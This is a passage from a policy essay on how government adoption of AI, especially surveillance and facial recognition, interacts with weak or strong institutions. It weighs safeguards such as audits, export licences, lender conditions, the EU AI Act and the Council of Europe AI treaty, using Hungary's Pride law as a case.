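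This government could also end democracy. V-Dem records 64 episodes, 41 of which ended in breakdown. If the unfinished episodes are counted as survivals, the odds of breakdown are 41 ÷ 23 = 1.8. According to V-Dem, a strong judiciary and long experience of democracy make breakdown less likely. If they cut the odds to a quarter of that, or 0.45, the probability of breakdown over the whole episode is 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 31 per cent, with a reasonable range of 15 to 45 per cent. The merged database would account for only a small part of that probability.

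The analyst should revise the forecast often, because a democracy is less likely to recover the longer its decline lasts. V-Dem found that where democracies recovered, the decline stopped after about four years on average. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has regained its earlier level after breaking down in an episode that lasted more than ten years.

### Why the ranges are so wide

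There are few comparable past cases. Re: Russia, citing V-Dem's research, counts 105 episodes of movement towards autocracy in 75 countries between 1970 and 2024. Sorting them by four yes-or-no features, such as whether the courts were strong and whether the AI purchase followed protests, would create 16 groups with an average of fewer than seven episodes each. Most of those episodes began before governments had AI significant enough to study.

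The main datasets also end before capable language models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The data on Huawei projects end in 2017, on Chinese police contracts in 2020 and on surveillance AI deals in 2021. Institutions may take years to respond to AI, too. Coppedge and colleagues used eight years of history to predict each country's next score, while a system bought in 2024 has been running for about two.

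Studies of cameras and telephone networks are a poor guide to the effects of language models, which can do much of the reading and report-writing that cameras leave to people. These older studies may understate the danger in autocracies that, like Uganda, could buy equipment but lacked trained staff. They may also understate what a small newspaper or audit office can now do with the same models. The first error would make a forecast too optimistic and the second would make it too pessimistic, and nobody has measured which is larger.

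### A test for AI adopted since 2023

A better study would measure the interaction between AI and institutions directly. It would need the following parts:

1. A register of government AI systems that began operating in or after January 2023, with the date of first use, the purpose, the controlling office and the number of people covered. Contract dates are not enough, because some systems never run.
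2. Scores for constraints, capacity and polarisation from 2018 to 2022, before any of these systems began operating.
3. Comparison countries that resembled each adopter for at least five years beforehand but had not yet adopted. Van Lit's matching method could supply them. Late deliveries would help too, since a shipping delay has little to do with a ruler's plans.
4. Outcomes for both rulers and officials, including arrests for speech, court orders that the government obeyed, and penalties after audits.
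5. A published plan, written before anyone sees the results, that states which systems and outcomes count.

For each kind of system, the researchers would estimate

effect of AI = b + d × constraints + e × capacity + f × (constraints × capacity)

At a given level of capacity, each extra point on the constraints scale changes the effect of AI by d + f × capacity. The results would support the World Bank's claim only if the estimated effect of AI had opposite signs under weak and strong constraints.

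The researchers should also fit a model that allows for nonlinear relationships. Coppedge and colleagues found that their flexible model forecast about 10 per cent more accurately than the best linear one. The linear model showed no direct effect of national income on democracy, but the flexible one showed an effect whose direction depended on how developed the country was. AI could likewise have opposite effects in different countries that average to zero.

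Expert scores should not be the only outcome measure, because experts may have become too quick to see backsliding. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* describes one possible check. The method trains a model to predict democracy scores from easily observed facts, using only years before the recent wave of backsliding, and then uses the model to score later years.

The hardest problem is that there are too few countries. If half of them adopt AI and half have strong constraints, the standard error of the interaction between adoption and constraints is twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect then takes four times as many countries as detecting the average effect, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. If 40 countries were enough for the average effect, the study would need 160 for the larger interaction and 640 for the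 smaller one, but V-Dem scores only 179.

Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing districts within a country, where a government can use a lottery to decide which districts get a procurement or benefits system first. Local courts, newspapers and elections differ between districts, as electoral competition did in Punjab. Few autocrats would agree to a lottery for police cameras, so evidence on surveillance would still depend mostly on comparisons between countries. A system that started in 2025 would have three full years of outcomes by the end of 2028, and V-Dem would publish its 2028 scores in 2029.

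## Policies for weak and for accountable institutions

Governments will sign many more AI contracts before researchers can measure how AI and institutions interact, so they have to choose safeguards based on existing evidence. Most of the usual proposals rely on judges or regulators to enforce rules, but this enforcement is least reliable in the countries where officials are most likely to break them.

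Suppose that, without safeguards, police would misuse facial recognition in 60 per cent of countries with weak constraints and 10 per cent of those with strong ones. Suppose also that courts able to hear complaints would prevent 10 per cent of the misuse in the first group and 80 per cent in the second. If suppliers instead refused to sell to any police force that would misuse the system, 70 per cent of those forces would find another seller.

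| Countries where misuse occurs | Weak constraints | Strong constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | 60% | 10% |
| **Courts can hear complaints** | 54% | 2% |
| **Suppliers refuse, but most buyers switch** | 42% | 7% |

These invented figures illustrate why it matters who enforces a safeguard. Under weak constraints, a refusal that most buyers evade still prevents three times as much misuse as the courts do, but under strong constraints the courts prevent far more than the refusal.

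### Rules a country enforces on itself

Many reformers want a law that authorises each system before officials can use it. Such a law makes the government state what the system is for and whom it may target. A British court stopped South Wales Police's cameras partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Police forces tend to object that they need to test equipment before anyone can write sensible rules for it.

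But requiring a legal basis for police surveillance does little to protect people if the legislature never refuses the government. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing the authorities to ban Pride marches and fine people up to €500 for attending a banned protest. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, the same law let them use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including marchers. Giving police this legal basis made the threat to protesters worse. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that parliament had rushed the changes through without consulting the public.

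Keeping databases separate depends less on later enforcement. Judges limited several transfers of American records after the data had moved, and no court order can erase what officials have learned from the copies. If tax, health and police records sit on different systems under different managers, merging them takes longer and more people notice. Finance ministries and fraud investigators dislike this separation because matching records helps them catch theft.

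The World Bank recommends nearly the opposite, urging governments to connect data across agencies instead of keeping them in separate systems. It cites an exchange in the Indian state of Telangana that combines health, farming and other data. This makes sense because officials can't use records scattered among paper files and old computers. Estonia's X-Road, which the bank also praises, is a compromise. Each agency keeps its own records and answers specific requests, so a welfare office can ask whether a family earns less than the limit without receiving the family's tax file. A determined government could still order every agency to answer millions of requests, but it would have to involve many more people than it would with one merged database.

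Independent auditors need access to the system, the skill to test it and permission to publish what they find. Brazil's audit court can suspend a tender itself, while Ukraine's State Audit Service belongs to the executive whose purchases it checks. Vendors often resist audits by claiming trade secrecy, and ministries also have an interest in avoiding embarrassment. The Dutch government refused to explain even to a court how SyRI worked. Where no auditor is independent of the ruler, publishing the contracts and test results at least lets outsiders do some of the auditing, though a ruler who has captured the auditors has little reason to publish them.

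A right to contest decisions helps only people who have the means to use it, and few of Robodebt's victims did. A better rule would stop an agency from collecting a disputed debt until it had proved that the debt was owed. A slow or indifferent official would then delay the government's claim rather than the citizen's appeal.

Treasuries oppose this because proof takes staff time, but the cost can be modest. If each of Robodebt's 433,000 cases had taken five hours to check, and an official works 1,650 hours a year, the checks would have occupied about 1,300 officials for a year. At A$100,000 each, they would have cost about A$130 million, less than a quarter of the A$587 million the government later paid in compensation.

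An expiry date also shuts a system down unless the legislature votes to keep it. In 2015 an approaching expiry date gave members of the US Congress the leverage to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Expiry dates don't guarantee that a power will end, though. Congress renewed a different power, to collect foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and a legislature controlled by the ruler will renew any power the ruler wants to keep. Security agencies dislike expiry dates because a lapse could interrupt investigations and because they have to justify the power again each time.

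Courts, legislatures and audit offices also need staff who understand the systems they judge. The World Bank argues that the skills governments most need are evaluating vendors' claims, understanding how staff work and connecting data safely, rather than training models. It reports that an Indian platform has taken more than 1.3 million officials through AI courses. If ministries get most of the new skills, state capacity will grow faster than the constraints on it, which is how a country leaves Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor. Sharing a few engineers between the courts and the audit office is sensible and would cost little, but the idea is mostly untested, and ministers may prefer less informed scrutiny.

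Regulators in poorer countries can sometimes act with the laws they already have. The World Bank gives three examples. Senegal's data protection commission blocked the use of facial recognition to monitor employees, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that AI cannot replace human judgment in court decisions, and the Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit images. None of these successes restrained the police or an intelligence agency. The bank also accepts that many developing countries have modern privacy laws but lack the resources to enforce them.

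### Sellers and their governments

An exporter's government can require a licence for surveillance AI and refuse it when the buyer is likely to use the equipment for repression. It doesn't need courts in the buyer's country to cooperate. The European Union adopted rules of this kind in 2021 for some surveillance technology. In 2019, the United States restricted sales of American components to several Chinese facial recognition companies because of the repression in Xinjiang. That can make the companies' products worse or more expensive, but it doesn't limit whom they can sell to.

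Manufacturers object that export controls would send their customers to competitors. The objection has some force, because the market has many sellers. In Beraja and colleagues' dataset on surveillance AI, Chinese and American firms together made 465 of the 1,636 deals, and firms from other countries made the remaining 72 per cent. Even if the United States and China stopped exports, most buyers could probably find another supplier.

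It is harder to establish whether buyers refused by one supplier switch to another. China already sold more to autocracies and weak democracies before three American companies adopted their bans, so the bans do not explain that pattern. The pattern also means that those companies had few such customers to lose, which makes the bans a poor test of switching. Ethiopia's government bought spyware from two companies, which suggests that switching is easy, at least for spyware. A careful study would follow individual police forces after a supplier refuses them and record whether they buy elsewhere, what they pay and how well the replacement works.

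Skilled engineers are harder to replace than cameras. Uganda's police had the equipment to spy on Bobi Wine but needed Huawei's engineers to break into his messages. A licence that covers training, maintenance and seconded staff could therefore prevent more harm in a low-capacity state than one that covers only hardware. Such a licence would do less in a country like China, which trains its own engineers.

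Companies can also check their customers before a sale. The evidence on purchases during unrest suggests treating an order from an autocracy or weak democracy in a year of large protests as a reason to delay. Officials could get around a fixed waiting period by buying earlier, but they would then have to buy before they knew they needed the equipment. The rule would also delay some innocent purchases. Sales staff paid on commission are bad judges of which purchases are innocent, and an outside licensing office would judge better.

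Contracts can limit how a customer uses a system after the sale, but these limits are only useful if the supplier can detect violations and act on them. A company that runs software on its own servers can see some of the use and cut off the service, but one that has handed over a working copy may be able to do neither, as Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon. Supplier control conflicts with the World Bank's good advice that governments avoid depending on a single vendor and write contracts that make switching easy. A buyer that can switch easily is safer from a foreign company's whims, but also freer to ignore the company's rules on human rights.

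Democracies have more influence as customers than they have used. Averages for the 100 largest economies imply that mature democracies account for about two-thirds of all surveillance AI deals ((48 × 18.2) ÷ (48 × 18.2 + 52 × 8.5) = 66 per cent) and about 40 per cent of China's. They could refuse to buy from any company, Chinese or not, that sells without checking who will use its systems. Carrozza and colleagues note that the companies supplying authoritarian governments often sell in democratic markets too. City councils and police forces would object to losing cheap cameras, and some companies might prefer to keep their sales to autocracies. But a supplier that had to choose between these markets would have more to lose than one banned by a rival government.

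Beraja and colleagues propose treating trade in AI like trade in other products that harm people outside the deal. The buyer and seller both gain from a surveillance contract, while the people being watched are harmed and have no say in it. The usual remedy is a rule that all the main sellers accept. Those sellers would have to include China, whose government has no evident reason to agree.

### Lenders and donors

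A development bank can require a data protection law, a published contract or an outside evaluation as a condition of funding a digital project, and withhold payments if the borrower doesn't comply. Borrowers complain, with some justification, that foreigners are overruling their governments, and the bank's own staff may dislike holding up a project they have spent years preparing.

Conditions on past loans have a mixed record at best. In 2000 the economists David Dollar and Jakob Svensson examined 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank and found that domestic political factors, such as whether the leader had been elected, predicted success about three-quarters of the time. The bank's effort on a programme made no detectable difference. Lenders seem to have been better at helping governments that already wanted to reform than at persuading reluctant ones.

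The World Bank tried the harder approach in Chad, where it helped finance an oil pipeline on condition that the government reserve most of its oil income for needs such as health and education, with a committee to watch the spending. Once the oil was flowing, the government loosened the law that reserved the income. The bank suspended its loans in 2006, but rising oil prices meant that Chad no longer needed them. In 2008 Chad repaid the pipeline loan ahead of schedule, and the bank withdrew. A condition on a camera system would fail in the same way if the money came first or if another lender offered the same equipment with fewer conditions, as Chinese state lenders might.

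The EU had much more money to withhold from Hungary. It held back more than €35 billion while Viktor Orbán was in office, according to Washington Blade, citing corruption, the rule of law and other concerns. His parliament passed the facial recognition law anyway. The lost money may have helped his opponent, Péter Magyar, who promised voters he would recover it, but a lender can hardly rely on an election like that.

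Narrow conditions are more likely to work. When India's federal government froze Bihar's employment funds over missing paperwork, the state took about three months to restore normal payments. Paperwork is easy to check, and Bihar had no other source for the money. For an AI project, a lender could require the borrower to publish the contract and name the office in charge before the first payment. Kasenally's account of Mauritius suggests this would have helped civic groups there, who had to campaign against the cameras without seeing the terms. A promise to strengthen the judiciary is much harder to verify, so a government can appear to keep it for years without doing so.

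Lenders also need to choose what to withhold. If the police misuse a camera, freezing the health ministry's budget hurts patients. Lenders can affect the officials responsible more directly by refusing to finance the cameras or any link between clinic records and the police database.

### European law and a march in Budapest

The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to put surveillance rules above national governments. It bans police from using AI to identify people in public in real time, except for purposes such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack, finding missing people or investigating serious crimes. But it does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security. An interior minister could move protest monitoring from the police to an intelligence service and claim that the Act no longer covered it.

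The ban also depends on timing. A spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told Euronews (2025) that the legality of Hungary's law under the Act would depend on whether police scanned marchers live or analysed the footage afterwards. That distinction makes little difference to someone who stays at home because she fears a fine, since police can identify marchers just as well by running the same images through the same software that evening.

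Later analysis falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require safeguards but don't ban it. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) dates to 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, law enforcement and border management among the uses affected, and attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards ready. Companies can fairly argue that they can't comply with unfinished standards. But the delay also applies to police, so people whom police wrongly identify in the meantime get less protection.

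National authorities also do much of the enforcement. The amending law gives the EU's AI Office more responsibility where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. But according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, it leaves oversight of AI in law enforcement, border management and the courts to national authorities. If a country's police misuse an AI system, enforcing the European rules therefore still depends partly on that country's own regulators.

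Hungary's Pride law was an early test of all this. Civil society organisations asked the Commission for interim measures against the law, and EFF reported in 2025 that the Commission had not responded. In June 2025, more than 100,000 people marched in defiance of the ban, according to Washington Blade, though nobody knows how many others stayed away. The law may have failed to stop the marchers because fining so many people would have been difficult and embarrassing.

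The Commission had sued Hungary in 2022 over the underlying restrictions on LGBTQ content, and the EU's top court ruled against the restrictions on 21 April 2026. Orbán lost power after an election that same month. On 27 June, tens of thousands joined the first Pride march since his defeat (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Hungary holds first post-Orban Budapest Pride march*). Provisions the authorities could use to harass marchers were still in force nine days earlier, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), but the new government was less willing to use them.

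In October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports that Magyar presented the change as bringing Hungary into line with EU rules. European law had not made Orbán give way, but it gave his successor a standard to meet and a reason to meet it quickly. Amending the child protection law does not remove the power to identify petty offenders by their faces, which comes from separate legislation, so a future government could use that power against a different march.

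### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Each party must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the treaty, people affected by an AI system should get enough information to contest its decisions and be able to complain to an authority (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

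These duties come with large exceptions. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. Each party's remedies have to be "consistent with its domestic legal system", so a country whose courts seldom rule against the government can comply with remedies that are mostly ineffective. The treaty creates no court. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

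Twenty countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Signatories include the United States, Israel, Ukraine and Albania. China, Russia and the 11 African countries in the Institute of Development Studies' report on smart city cameras have not signed.

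Signing the treaty is also weak evidence of good intentions. Georgia signed on the first day, and its authorities have since used facial recognition to fine people at anti-government protests. The treaty could still become useful in countries like Albania or Moldova that want to join the EU, because their governments would gain from a good report. It offers much less to citizens of a country whose ruler wants nothing from the other members.

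### Adopt now or safeguards first

In announcing its 2026 report, the World Bank (2026) argued that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided they act fast to close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutional quality. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said these countries "must hurry". The report itself recommends adopting AI "with care but without delay". It advises governments to start with voluntary industry standards, apply existing laws where the standards fail, and write new rules where gaps remain.

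Carrozza and colleagues want clearer limits on where governments may use facial recognition and similar tools. They warn that a network connected to national identity databases is politically and practically hard to remove, even after the government that bought it has gone. They do not oppose AI in poor countries generally, and the World Bank's examples are mostly weather forecasts, medical scans and help for teachers. The two sides disagree more about what a government with weak courts will do next than about any of these tools.

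How long a country should wait depends on what it loses in the meantime and how long a mistake would last. The figures below are invented and assume that two years of preparation would halve the chance of serious misuse.

| | Farm advice service | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit per year** | 10 | 2 |
| **Cost of waiting two years** | 20 | 4 |
| **Chance of serious misuse without safeguards** | 10% | 40% |
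| **Harm per year of misuse** | 5 | 20 |
| **Years needed to remove the system** | 1 | 10 |
| **Expected harm without safeguards** | 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 × 20 × 10 = 80 |
| **Expected harm that safeguards avoid** | 0.25 | 40 |

If the government waits for safeguards, the farmers lose 20 to avoid an expected harm of 0.25, so it should start the service now. For facial recognition, waiting gives up 4 to avoid an expected harm of 40. Most of that difference comes from lock-in. If the government could remove the cameras within a year, safeguards would avoid a harm of only 4, equal to the benefit lost by waiting.

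The African systems that the Institute of Development Studies examined had no proven effect on serious crime, which supports the low benefit assigned to facial recognition. That rating is still debatable, and police would contest it. The benefits of the service tools are better documented in some places. The World Bank reports that AI weather forecasts in Telangana led some farmers to invest up to a third more and saved others as much as $560 each. People who need such help today have a strong case against waiting for a better judiciary, which could take a generation.

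Evidence is thinner in health care. The World Bank found only 17 studies that measured how AI for frontline health workers affected patients' health, the quality of care or efficiency in places with few resources. Local conditions also matter. A tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from richer countries, and in Bangladesh a program that used phone data was worse at finding poor households than the traditional methods. A government can introduce such tools soon in only some districts, for instance by choosing the first ones by lottery, as Bihar did.

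The table also assumes that safeguards work once they exist. In a country where the ruler controls the courts, two years of preparation may produce an impressive law without changing the chance of misuse. Waiting would then prevent no harm, and the right comparison is between buying the cameras and never buying them. With these figures, even ten years of benefits total only 20, while the expected harm is 80.

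Starting with voluntary standards makes more sense for companies than for police, because a company that ignores a respected standard may lose customers, while citizens can't choose another police force. The World Bank accepts that governments may need new laws to limit surveillance of people without their consent and to regulate purchases of high-risk AI. For facial recognition, governments should pass those laws before signing a contract, because a police force that already owns the system has a reason to oppose them.

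A low-risk tool can also become dangerous. A weather service needs to know where a village is, but not who lives there. If it asks farmers to register with a national identity number and shares the register with other ministries, the government gains a current list of people's phone numbers and locations. A tool's risk classification should therefore depend on which records it holds and who can search them. Giving the police access should require new approval, as a new system would.

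Governments also have to decide which public institutions get AI first. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, and in Brazil a program takes five seconds to check whether an appeal can go to the Supreme Court, a task that used to take 40 minutes. Giving such tools to courts and auditors before the police get facial recognition would let a poor country adopt AI quickly without strengthening the executive first. Interior ministries usually have larger budgets and more influence than audit offices, so they will tend to get AI first unless a legislature or a lender insists on a different order.
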